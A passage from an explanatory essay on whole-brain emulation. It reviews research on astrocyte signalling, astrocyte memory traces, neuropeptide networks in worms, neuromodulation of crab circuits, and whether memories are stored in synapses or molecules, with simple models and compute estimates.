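How the astrocytes affected the neurons that control swimming was still unclear. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced the pathway by blocking or triggering each step.

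| Step | What the researchers did | Effect on the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine activates astrocytes | Blocked one type of norepinephrine receptor (α1) | Gave up less, but still made the initial extra effort |
| Calcium rises in astrocytes | Made astrocytes pump calcium out | Released less ATP and stayed passive for less time |
| Astrocytes release ATP | Released extra ATP with a flash of ultraviolet light | Gave up sooner |
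| Enzymes outside the cell turn ATP into adenosine | Blocked one of the enzymes | Gave up less |
| Adenosine acts on neurons | Blocked adenosine receptors with caffeine or a more specific drug | Gave up less |

The adenosine excites a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. Blocking the receptors for ATP itself did not keep the fish swimming, which suggests that ATP matters here only as a source of adenosine. To check that the ATP came from astrocytes, Chen and colleagues silenced the neurons with a drug and activated the astrocytes directly, and ATP still rose.

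Norepinephrine neurons also cause the burst of effort before the fish gives up, but through different receptors and without the rise in astrocyte calcium. The same neurons therefore drive swimming at first and then stop it by the slower route through astrocytes. A wiring diagram of the fish's neurons would not show how they stop it, because no synapse carries that signal from the astrocyte to the hindbrain.

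Most of the drugs reached the whole fish, so some of their effects may have come from elsewhere in the body, and caffeine does more than block adenosine receptors. But the results agree across several drugs, genetic changes and direct measurements of calcium, ATP and adenosine. The evidence is much stronger than that from earlier experiments on gliotransmission, because the pathway operates during a natural behaviour.

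### The same pathway in mice and flies

*Science* published two companion papers that were first posted as preprints in 2024. One of them, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports experiments on slices of mouse hippocampus. Norepinephrine weakens synapses there by making the sending neuron less likely to release its neurotransmitter. Neuroscientists had assumed for decades that it does this by acting on neurons.

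When the researchers deleted the relevant norepinephrine receptor from neurons, norepinephrine weakened the synapses as before. The effect disappeared when they deleted the receptor from astrocytes instead. The deletions were incomplete, so the neurons may have kept some receptors. But a smaller measured loss of the gene in astrocytes (37%, compared with 46% in neurons) was enough to remove the effect.

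Adenosine was again the final messenger. In mice without an enzyme that produces it outside cells, norepinephrine didn't weaken the synapses, but adding adenosine still did. The experiments covered one type of synapse in slices of tissue, so they don't show that norepinephrine always works through astrocytes. Lefton and colleagues call for re-examining norepinephrine's other effects, such as those on the excitability of neurons.

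The other companion paper, *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), suggests that astrocytes do more than pass on a norepinephrine signal after a delay. In nervous systems removed from fly larvae, with the neurons silenced, astrocytes didn't at first respond to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. They responded to all four about three minutes after exposure to tyramine, one of the fly's counterparts of norepinephrine.

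The researchers could explain the change for dopamine. Astrocytes normally pull their dopamine receptors in from the cell surface, and tyramine seems to keep more of them on the surface. A drug that blocks this withdrawal made the astrocytes respond to dopamine without any tyramine. The drug also made dopamine increase, rather than reduce, the activity of the neurons that release it. This reversal disappeared when the researchers removed the dopamine receptor from astrocytes. Larvae without that receptor in their astrocytes also took longer to right themselves when rolled onto their backs.

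Guttenplan and colleagues found a similar effect in cultured rat astrocytes, which responded to a previously ineffective dose of dopamine after exposure to norepinephrine. It is not yet clear whether arousal switches this response on in mammals or only strengthens it.

If astrocytes only turned norepinephrine into adenosine, a modeller could leave them out and give norepinephrine a delayed effect on neurons. The fly experiments make this shortcut less reliable, because the effect of one chemical can depend on whether another arrived several minutes earlier. Tracking calcium alone wouldn't capture this history. When the researchers raised calcium in fly astrocytes by another route, to about the level tyramine produces, the cells remained unresponsive to the other neurotransmitters.

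### Do astrocytes store memories?

To emulate a particular person, a scan would have to capture much more if astrocytes also hold part of the engram, the physical trace of a memory. The standard evidence for engrams in neurons comes from fear conditioning, in which mice receive mild shocks in a chamber and later freeze when they return to it. Neurons active during learning switch on the gene *Fos*, which researchers can use to label them. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed the neurons recruited during learning and erased the memory, while destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012 Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated labelled neurons and made mice freeze in a place where they had never received a shock.

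Benjamin Deneen's group at Baylor College of Medicine applied similar tests to astrocytes in the hippocampus. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall* reports that 2 to 3% of them had switched on *Fos* 90 minutes after conditioning. Reactivating the astrocytes labelled during learning made mice freeze in a neutral place, but activating other astrocytes didn't. When the researchers removed a protein called NFIA from the labelled astrocytes, the mice no longer recalled the fear memory normally, but they still recalled it when the engram neurons were activated directly. The memory had evidently survived in the neurons, so the astrocytes seem to have helped the mice retrieve it.

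Jun Nagai's group at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science found a different pattern. In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) let mice get used to the chamber for three days, then labelled astrocytes across most of the brain. Conditioning recruited few more astrocytes than the same procedure without shocks, but recall a day later recruited many, especially in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The researchers suspect that Deneen's group had detected a response to the unfamiliar chamber. When they didn't let the mice get used to it first, they also saw widespread *Fos* in astrocytes after conditioning.

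Dewa and colleagues propose that the frightening experience causes some astrocytes to make more norepinephrine receptors over the following day, and that at recall, norepinephrine and signals from nearby engram neurons together switch on *Fos* in these astrocytes. Recall makes a memory temporarily unstable, and they found that interfering with this signalling changed how stable and precise the memory was afterwards. An astrocyte can therefore carry a trace of an experience for at least a day, even if the content of the memory is stored elsewhere.

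*Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) reports that Marta Navarrete of the Cajal Neuroscience Center goes further and argues for an "astroengram". Her group trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water and labelled the astrocytes that were active in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. Reactivating these cells strengthened the mice's existing preference for one of two dispensers, and silencing them made the mice visit both more evenly. Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are both necessary and sufficient for memory.

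Nagai thinks it is too early to call astrocytes part of the engram. He still considers neurons its core, because manipulating them can switch a memory on or off, and no experiment has shown the same for astrocytes. Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal objects that the studies may confuse memory with emotional state. Murphy-Royal's group reduced the receptors for adrenaline-like signals on astrocytes in the mouse amygdala, and the mice became fearless enough to peer over the edge of a raised platform. If activating astrocytes simply makes a mouse afraid, it will freeze whether or not it remembers anything. Murphy-Royal also notes that the calcium response in Nagai's study lasts about two weeks at most, which may be too short for a lifelong memory.

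The sugar-water experiment avoids the problem of fear, but reward also involves emotion, so a stronger preference for a favourite dispenser could reflect greater motivation. *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs* raises a separate technical concern, that using light to control large groups of astrocytes may push them outside their normal range of activity.

To settle the dispute, researchers propose labeling the astrocytes recruited during learning, then reactivating them while silencing the surrounding engram neurons. If the mouse still recalled the event, and froze only in response to the cue it had learned to fear, this would be strong evidence that astrocytes store memories. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as Murphy-Royal points out, the silenced neurons are the ones that drive freezing, so the mouse might not freeze even if its astrocytes held the memory.

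Researchers don't yet have the tools to do this well. Nagai's method damps astrocyte signals permanently, so it can't isolate the moment of recall. Signals can also leak between astrocytes through gap junctions. The reverse experiment, resetting the astrocytes after learning and leaving the neurons alone, would also be useful for brain emulation. If old memories survived, an emulation could start its astrocytes in a standard state. The NFIA experiment suggests that the memories would survive, but normal recall might suffer until the astrocytes had recovered.

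### A model with extra memory

Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov have shown mathematically how astrocytes could increase a network's memory capacity. Their model is an associative memory, which retrieves a whole stored pattern from part of it. Classical models of this kind store memories in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and the number of patterns they can hold grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

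Kozachkov and colleagues add an astrocyte whose branches contact the synapses and influence each other. The state of one synapse can then affect another, even if they share no neuron. A network of N neurons has up to N² synapses, and the number of pairs of synapses grows as N⁴. A network of 100 neurons can have 10,000 synapses and about 50 million pairs. If learning can adjust the link within each pair, the network has many more places to store information, and its capacity grows faster than the number of neurons.

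This demonstrates what astrocytes could do, but Yamamoto and Takano note that models of this type still need experimental tests. Nobody has shown that real astrocytes contain separately adjustable links between synapses, or that such links would last for years. Astrocytes with such lasting links would be very demanding to emulate. An astrocyte that reaches 2 million synapses could link about 2 trillion pairs of them, although many are probably too far apart to interact in this way.

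### What an emulation would have to add

The experiments on arousal require something much simpler. A minimal model could give each astrocyte one slow variable c, for its calcium level, which obeys

τ · dc/dt = −c + k · n(t)

where n(t) is the amount of norepinephrine around the cell and k is the cell's sensitivity to it. This has the same form as the equation for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but the time constant τ is tens of seconds instead of about 10 milliseconds. When c passes a threshold θ, the model releases adenosine, which changes the activity of nearby neurons or synapses.

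With a steady supply of norepinephrine, c climbs towards k·n and reaches the threshold after a time

t = τ · ln( k·n / (k·n − θ) )

With illustrative values of 30 seconds for τ and half of k·n for the threshold, this takes about 21 seconds, roughly as long as a zebrafish struggles before it gives up. Lefton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether an astrocyte's output has a threshold, rises in proportion to calcium or follows some other rule. Modelling the fly results would require at least one more slow variable, for how responsive the cell is to other neurotransmitters.

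A slow variable needs little computation because the model can update it rarely. Suppose each astrocyte has one such variable, updated 10 times a second, and each update takes 10 operations. If there is one astrocyte for every neuron, this adds 100 operations per second per neuron. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs about 5,000 operations per second, so the astrocytes would add 2%.

Simulating astrocytes takes more computation if they act locally. If each group of ten synapses needs its own variable, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would need 1,000 variables, or 100,000 operations per second at the same update rate. That is 20 times as many operations as the integrate-and-fire neuron needs, but less than a tenth as many as a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs. Fast local calcium signals might need more frequent updates.

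Finding the right values is harder. An electron microscope scan shows an astrocyte's shape and which synapses it touches, but not how many receptors are active on its surface or how fast the enzymes around it work. Chen and colleagues suggest that every step of the pathway could vary between brain regions. In the two vertebrate studies, adenosine excites inhibitory neurons in the fish's hindbrain but weakens excitatory synapses in the mouse hippocampus. It can even be uncertain whether an astrocyte increases or decreases neuronal activity. Guttenplan told The Transmitter (*Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*) that calcium's effects are less clear in astrocytes than in neurons.

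For a model of species-typical behaviour, researchers could estimate these values for each region and cell type from experiments on other animals. The calcium level at the moment of the scan would matter little, because it fades within minutes. An emulation of a generic human mind would probably need the same slow variables to give up on hopeless tasks or become alert at a normal pace. If neurons store the memories, an emulation of a particular person could start with standard values for its astrocytes, though this might destabilise some memories that the person had formed or recalled in the last few days. If Navarrete is right, the standard values would erase some of the person's memories.

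### Myelin and conduction delays

Myelin, the sheath that oligodendrocytes wrap around axons, affects when signals arrive. A spike takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres along an axon that conducts at 1 metre per second, but only 10 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. This difference is as long as many of the time windows in which neurons combine their inputs, so an emulation needs a realistic delay for each long connection. A modeller can estimate the conduction speed from the thickness of the axon and its myelin, which an electron microscope can show, so the emulation doesn't need to simulate the oligodendrocytes to get the delay. In an emulation that runs for a short time, the delay could be a constant. But experience can change myelin over days to weeks, and The Transmitter mentions evidence that oligodendrocytes take part in forming memories. An emulation that has to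 learn for years may need rules for adjusting its delays as well as its synapses.

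## Which chemical signals between neurons must be included?

An electron microscope shows where neurons form synapses, but it reveals very little about neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Shiu and colleagues partly made up for this in the fly by predicting each neuron's neurotransmitter from the appearance of its synapses. But the same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another. Acetylcholine usually excites neurons, but it inhibits the worm's OLL neurons because they have an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride. Some neurons also release two neurotransmitters with opposite effects.

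Gap junctions are easy to miss because they lack the clusters of vesicles that mark a chemical synapse. FlyWire, the connectome behind Shiu's model, doesn't include them. The current that flows through a gap junction into cell i from cell j is

I_gap = g_gap · (u_j − u_i)

where u_i and u_j are the two voltages and g_gap is the conductance of the junction. Current runs from the higher voltage to the lower, so most gap junctions carry signals in both directions.

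Overlooking a gap junction can lead researchers to misunderstand a whole circuit. Marder (2015) recalls in *Understanding Brains* how she and Judith Eisen studied three types of neuron in the lobster's pyloric circuit in the early 1980s. Nine different wiring diagrams fitted their recordings. They found the right one by using light to inactivate neurons singly or in pairs. One neuron, LP, had seemed to inhibit the pacemaker neuron AB directly, but the signal reached AB through gap junctions between AB and a third type of cell.

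A wiring map also omits signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons package neuropeptides and many neuromodulators in containers called dense-core vesicles and release them into the surrounding fluid. The chemicals can drift to any nearby cell with a matching receptor.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton University measured how far signalling in the worm departs from its wiring (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They engineered worms in which a focused laser could activate one neuron while a microscope tracked calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They immobilised 113 worms but kept them awake, and stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Together, the recordings cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

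Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through other neurons. Pairs with a direct synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected, but in many of them the second neuron consistently did not respond.

To predict responses from the wiring, Randi and colleagues built a model that set the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. But the model's R² was below zero, meaning it predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding connections, improved the match, but it was still poor.

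The researchers then tested 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts the release of dense-core vesicles and affects both neuropeptides and neuromodulators such as dopamine. In these worms, a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and neural responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

Fifty-three pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants, so they may communicate entirely outside synapses. In one pair, no synapse or gap junction joins the neurons, but the first makes two neuropeptides for which the second has receptors. Signals within these pairs were about as fast as those within other functionally connected pairs, and some neuropeptide signals arrived in less than a second. Neuropeptides can therefore act much like ordinary neurotransmitters, as well as slowly changing how excitable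 a cell is.

The 53 pairs are only 4% of the functional connections, but the true share is probably higher, because the screen would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at about 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may have been abnormal.

### The wiring does better with fitted strengths

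Signalling also differs from wiring in its large-scale organisation. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) used the same algorithm to divide the worm's head neurons into groups, first by their connections and then by their measured signals. The wiring gave 20 groups and the signals gave six. The two divisions had little overlap, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clearest exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed their own group both times. These neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

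Leifer's group later found that the connectome is a better guide to function than these results suggested. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a 2024 preprint, Matthew Creamer, Leifer and colleagues trained a model on part of the 2023 recordings. The model allowed connections only where the connectome has them, and learned their strengths from the data. In worms it wasn't trained on, it captured the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allowed. Models with a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that aren't in the connectome didn't help. Leifer told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that most signalling happens "along the wires".

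The connectome therefore seems to show which routes signals can take but not how strong they are. Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting the strengths, but their simplifying assumptions may have limited their model.

A trained model can imitate a neuropeptide signal with a chain of synapses, so the 92% figure doesn't show that an emulation can omit neuropeptides. In the 2023 recordings, functionally connected neurons were on average only 2.1 steps apart in the connectome, so a suitable chain usually exists. For example, the neuron RID activates three types of neuron in normal worms, but has little or no effect on them in *unc-31* mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. A model that strengthened such a route could match the recordings from normal worms but would wrongly predict the same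 response in the mutants.

Creamer accepts that signals outside synapses may be very important for individual connections, and that differences between animals could hide some of their contribution. The recordings also measured responses over only 30 seconds, so they provide little evidence about slower changes such as hunger or sleep.

### A second network without wires

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to each other through neuropeptides. It counts one neuron as connected to another if the first expresses the gene for a neuropeptide, the second expresses a matching receptor, and the two are close enough. The matches came from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations. The team kept 92 gene pairs in which a low concentration of the peptide (at most 500 nanomolar) half-activates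 the receptor.

Nobody knows exactly how far neuropeptides travel in the worm, so the researchers built two versions of the map. The strict version requires both neurons to have fibres in the same bundle, while the looser one requires only that they have fibres in the same region of the body.

| Network | Share of all possible connections |
|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines (neuromodulators such as dopamine) | 2.4% |
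| Neuropeptides, same bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

Even the strict neuropeptide network has almost 14 times as many connections as the synaptic one. It also links neurons that are isolated in the synaptic network. The worm dies without its two CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses but many potential neuropeptide connections, both incoming and outgoing.

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues report that only 5% of the neuron pairs in the strict neuropeptide network also have a synapse. This is mainly because the neuropeptide network is much larger than the synaptic one. The 1,522 pairs connected in both networks are about two thirds of all pairs with a synapse, roughly twice what chance would produce. Neuropeptides therefore connect many neurons that have no synapses with each other, but they could also alter most synaptic connections.

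The neuropeptide map shows which connections are possible, and many of them may be inactive most of the time. Only 6% of the neuron pairs in the signalling atlas were functionally connected by any route, whereas 34% of pairs in the strict map could signal through neuropeptides. Some of the missing signals may be too slow for the experiment to detect, or may change a neuron's excitability without raising its calcium.

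OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026) proposes adding 31,479 neuropeptide interactions to the project's worm model as a slow layer on top of the synapses. The developers would then check whether removing this layer reproduces the difference between normal worms and *unc-31* mutants. They would accept a correlation above 0.3, a low bar because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to mammals. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing neuropeptides may suit the worm because it is small, and that their signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a larger brain. But most neurons in the mouse cortex also make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them, and the human genome has about as many genes for neuropeptide receptors as the worm's. An emulation of a mammal probably can't omit neuropeptides, but it could track the concentration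 of each one in each small region of tissue, which is simpler than listing connected pairs of neurons.

### One circuit, several rhythms

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion shows how much these chemicals can change a circuit without rewiring it. The ganglion has only 26 to 30 neurons but produces two rhythms, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm every 5 to 15 seconds. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances modulate the ganglion.

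In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024) cut the nerve that supplies most of these substances. This leaves the connections within the pyloric circuit intact, but the rhythm slows greatly or breaks down. Adding a neuropeptide to the dish restores the rhythm in a form that depends on which peptide is used. With proctolin, the rhythm resembles the one in the intact system, while a peptide called CCAP makes the LP neuron fire much faster.

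A neuropeptide can change which rhythms a neuron takes part in. The LPG neuron normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, researchers added the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide and silenced the LP neuron, which the peptide's natural source also silences. LPG then alternated between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and long bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm.

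A modeller can represent such effects by making a parameter of the neuron equation depend on the concentration of the chemical. Proctolin, CCAP and a third peptide that Schneider and colleagues tested all activate the same inward current, called I_MI. Adding this current to the Hodgkin-Huxley equation gives

C · du/dt = I(t) − I_ion(u) − g(c) · p(u) · (u − E_MI)

g(c) = g_max · c / (c + K)

I_ion stands for the sodium, potassium and leak currents, p(u) is the fraction of the I_MI channels that are open at voltage u, and E_MI is the voltage the current drives the cell towards. The new parameter g(c) depends on the peptide's concentration c and reaches half its maximum when c equals K. The maximum, g_max, depends on how many receptors the cell has, and is zero if the cell has none. The same concentration can therefore excite one neuron strongly and leave its neighbour unaffected, which changes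 the balance of the circuit.

Schneider and colleagues used total concentrations of 1, 30 and 1,000 nanomolar. If K were 30 nanomolar, a value chosen for illustration, these concentrations would activate 3%, 50% and 97% of the maximum conductance.

Real neuromodulators are more complicated than this formula. *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* (Schneider, Fox and colleagues, 2021) found that proctolin also activates a second current, which appears only while the voltage is rising and is larger when the voltage rises faster. Proctolin's effect therefore depends on the circuit's ongoing activity as well as on its concentration. A 2014 review, *Dopamine*, reports that dopamine alters at least four currents in the pyloric circuit, as well as the strength of the circuit's synapses and the place where spikes start. A model would have to include dopamine's concentration in many terms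 of its equations.

Peptides that act on the same current can also interact. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* reports that the effects of proctolin and CCAP on the LP neuron add up at high concentrations, until the current reaches its maximum. If either concentration is low, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Schneider found that at 30 nanomolar, a mixture of peptides made the rhythms of different crabs more alike than a single peptide did at the same total concentration. This is encouraging for emulation, because the right chemical background might make some errors in a model's other conductances matter less. But the benefit disappeared at 1 and at 1,000 nanomolar, so a model would have to get the concentrations roughly right.

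### Where the missing values could come from

A neuromodulator's concentration rises and falls with its release and removal, so an emulation can calculate the concentration as it runs, and the scan probably doesn't need to capture it. But the scan or some other source must supply data on the receptors, because they determine g_max in every cell.

The easiest way to estimate which receptors a neuron has is from its cell type. If researchers know which receptor genes each type expresses, they can identify the types in a scan and assign typical values. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues built their map from this kind of data. But typical values may not transfer between species. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* found that the same types of neuron in closely related worms often express different neuropeptide receptors. An emulation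 of a human would therefore need data on human cells, since values from mice could be wrong. Gene expression also gives only a rough idea of how many working receptors a cell has, and averages for a type leave out differences between individuals.

Researchers could measure some of these differences in the brain being copied by attaching fluorescent labels to the receptors and imaging them with expansion microscopy. For neuromodulators, they would also have to label receptors on astrocytes, since some norepinephrine signals pass through these cells. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely neuropeptide receptors, so a complete survey would need many rounds of labelling. The images would show where the receptors are, but researchers would still have to find out what each receptor does to the cell.

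Recordings capture the combined effects of all these molecules, including unidentified ones. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) models the neurons that control the worm's crawling, taking their wiring from the connectome and their electrical properties from recordings. The model switches between forward and backward crawling at irregular intervals, as real worms do, and its builders think that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different parts in the switching. But researchers can't yet extend this approach to a human brain, because they can't stimulate and record billions of neurons one at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in larger brains to remain incomplete for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer function from structure and molecules.

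Edward Boyden of MIT and Konrad Körding of the University of Pennsylvania want to learn how to make that inference in the worm. Their paper *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) points out that existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and activity come from different animals, so researchers can't tell which molecular differences explain which differences in activity. They propose stimulating and recording the neurons of a living worm, then expanding the same worm and mapping its molecules and connections, and repeating this for many worms. A model trained on the results would have to predict the outcomes of new experiments, such as deleting an ion channel.

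Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, told the McGovern Institute (*Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*) that the failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. The failure is weaker evidence than Deng suggests, because modellers also lacked good recordings for most of the time they were trying, and Creamer's model did well once it had them. But that model needed recordings from living worms, which supports the proposal to collect them. If researchers could learn rules that predict the recordings from the molecular maps, they could apply those rules to brains that they can scan but can't record.

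Setting receptor levels by cell type may be enough to reproduce species-typical behaviour, and an emulation of a generic human mind could probably start that way too. Copying a particular person is harder. Drugs that act on neuromodulators can alter mood and character, so the person's own receptor levels may matter, and nobody yet knows how accurately a scan would have to measure them.

### Electric fields and quantum effects

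Neurons also influence each other through the weak electric fields their activity creates. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues reported that such fields changed the voltage of neurons in slices of rat cortex by less than half a millivolt, but could still shift the timing of their spikes, especially if the field changed slowly. In 2019, Dominique Durand's group found that slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut through the tissue. The main objection to including these fields is that synaptic input in a living brain is usually much stronger, so their effect on behaviour may be small. If they matter, a compartment model could calculate them from the positions of the neurons and the currents across their membranes, without any new measurements from the scan.

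Quantum effects would be a much bigger problem. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes in a cell's internal scaffolding, and Penrose argues that no ordinary computer could reproduce the process. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Max Tegmark's 2000 calculation against such ideas. He estimated that these quantum states would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, far less than the millisecond that a spike takes. Hameroff and colleagues replied in 2002 with an estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still at least ten times shorter than a spike.

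Supporters have since cited a 2024 experiment in which Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they also carry materials around the cell and support its structure, so the drug could have worked without any quantum effect.

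## Are memories and learning rules stored in molecules?

An emulation of a particular person has to start with that person's memories, and one meant to run for years also has to form new ones. Reproducing existing memories and forming new ones may require different amounts of biological detail.

All memories are stored in molecules in a trivial sense, because synapses are made of molecules. For emulation, it matters whether two brains with identical wiring and synaptic strengths could remember different things. If they couldn't, a scan that captures wiring and strengths also captures existing memories, whatever chemistry maintains them.

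### The case for synapses

The near-drowning cases show that old memories can survive without brain activity. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) points out that operations in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation show the same thing. It also cites experiments with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. These drugs disrupt a memory when given around the time of training, but have no effect on recall when given six or more days later.

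The experiments by Josselyn and Ramirez identified neurons that a fear memory depends on, but not which part of those neurons holds it. In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues targeted individual synapses. They trained mice to balance on a rotating rod and put a light-sensitive protein into the dendritic spines that had recently grown in the motor cortex. Light then shrank those spines, and the mice lost much of the skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task didn't have this effect.

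An emulation also requires synaptic strength to be visible in a scan. Simone Holler and colleagues tested this in 2021 by recording from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then finding the synapses between them with an electron microscope. Synaptic strength increased roughly linearly with size. According to the University of Zurich, each synapse also had several sites that can release neurotransmitter at the same moment, whereas the conventional view had been that a synapse releases only one packet at a time. The study covered a small number of connections of one type, so other kinds of synapse may need their own conversion from size to strength.

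Synapse size is an imperfect record. The review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that it changes considerably even without any apparent cause, although large synapses last longer than small ones. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spine itself must therefore mark its position.

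Synaptic strength may also matter less than the pattern of connections. In another 2015 experiment, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues taught mice to fear a chamber and then stopped their neurons from making new proteins. The synapses onto the mice's engram neurons did not strengthen, and the mice no longer froze in the chamber, but they did freeze when the researchers activated those neurons with light. The engram neurons had kept their preferential connections with each other, which suggests that the wiring held the memory and the strengthening made it accessible. This would make emulation easier, since connections are easier to map than strengths. However, activating the neurons directly skips most of the normal process of recall, so the freezing doesn't show how much of the original memory survived.

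### A time interval inside one cell

Experiments on the cerebellum challenge synaptic storage with better controls. If a tone always precedes a puff of air to the eye by a fixed interval, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, control this response. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second and inhibit the cells that trigger the blink, so the eyelid closes when the Purkinje cells pause. After training, the tone makes them pause at the right time for the blink.

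On the usual account, the tone activates different inputs to the Purkinje cell at different moments, and learning changes the strength of those active shortly before the puff, so the timing comes from the pattern of input. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues removed that pattern in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). They electrically stimulated the parallel fibres, the axons that synapse directly on the Purkinje cell, so that the input contained no information about elapsed time. The ferrets' Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right moment, even when a drug blocked the neighbouring inhibitory neurons. The researchers concluded that the Purkinje cell does the timing itself.

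In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues reanalysed recordings from ferrets trained on intervals of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. On a single trial, the pause is one unusually long gap between spikes. Its start and end times are both proportional to the trained interval. One volley of input is enough to trigger it, and later volleys don't change it.

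Randy Gallistel argues from such results that neuroscientists have been looking for memory in the wrong form. An animal has to store quantities, such as durations, in a form that later computations can use. Synaptic strength measures how much one neuron affects another, which makes it an awkward way to store a number. Gallistel and colleagues therefore want to search inside the cell for a molecular structure that encodes the interval.

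The experiments support storage within one cell more strongly than storage away from its synapses. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, propose a model in which each synapse on the Purkinje cell stores the interval chemically. Follow-up work has found that the pause depends on a glutamate receptor called mGlu7, and *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex* reports that blocking a type of potassium channel suppresses the pause. These results identify some of the machinery that produces the pause, but not what stores the interval.

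Even if Gallistel is right about the Purkinje cell, the brain may not store the memory of a childhood holiday in the same way. The experiments show that a cell can retain one short interval. Animals can learn blink intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds, so a cell that stores one to within 10% distinguishes about 31 values, or only five bits. Nobody knows how to read those bits from dead tissue. An emulation that started with the wrong intervals might time its blinks and other practised movements badly until it relearned them, which it could do only if its learning rules were right.

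### RNA from trained sea slugs

The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its siphon when touched. After a series of electric shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for about 50 seconds instead of about one. In 2018, Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues took RNA from the nervous systems of shocked slugs and injected it into unshocked slugs. The recipients then kept their siphons withdrawn for about 40 seconds, while RNA from unshocked donors didn't have this effect. The transfer failed when the researchers blocked DNA methylation, a chemical marking that changes which genes are active. They suggested that the memory consists of lasting changes in the cell nucleus.

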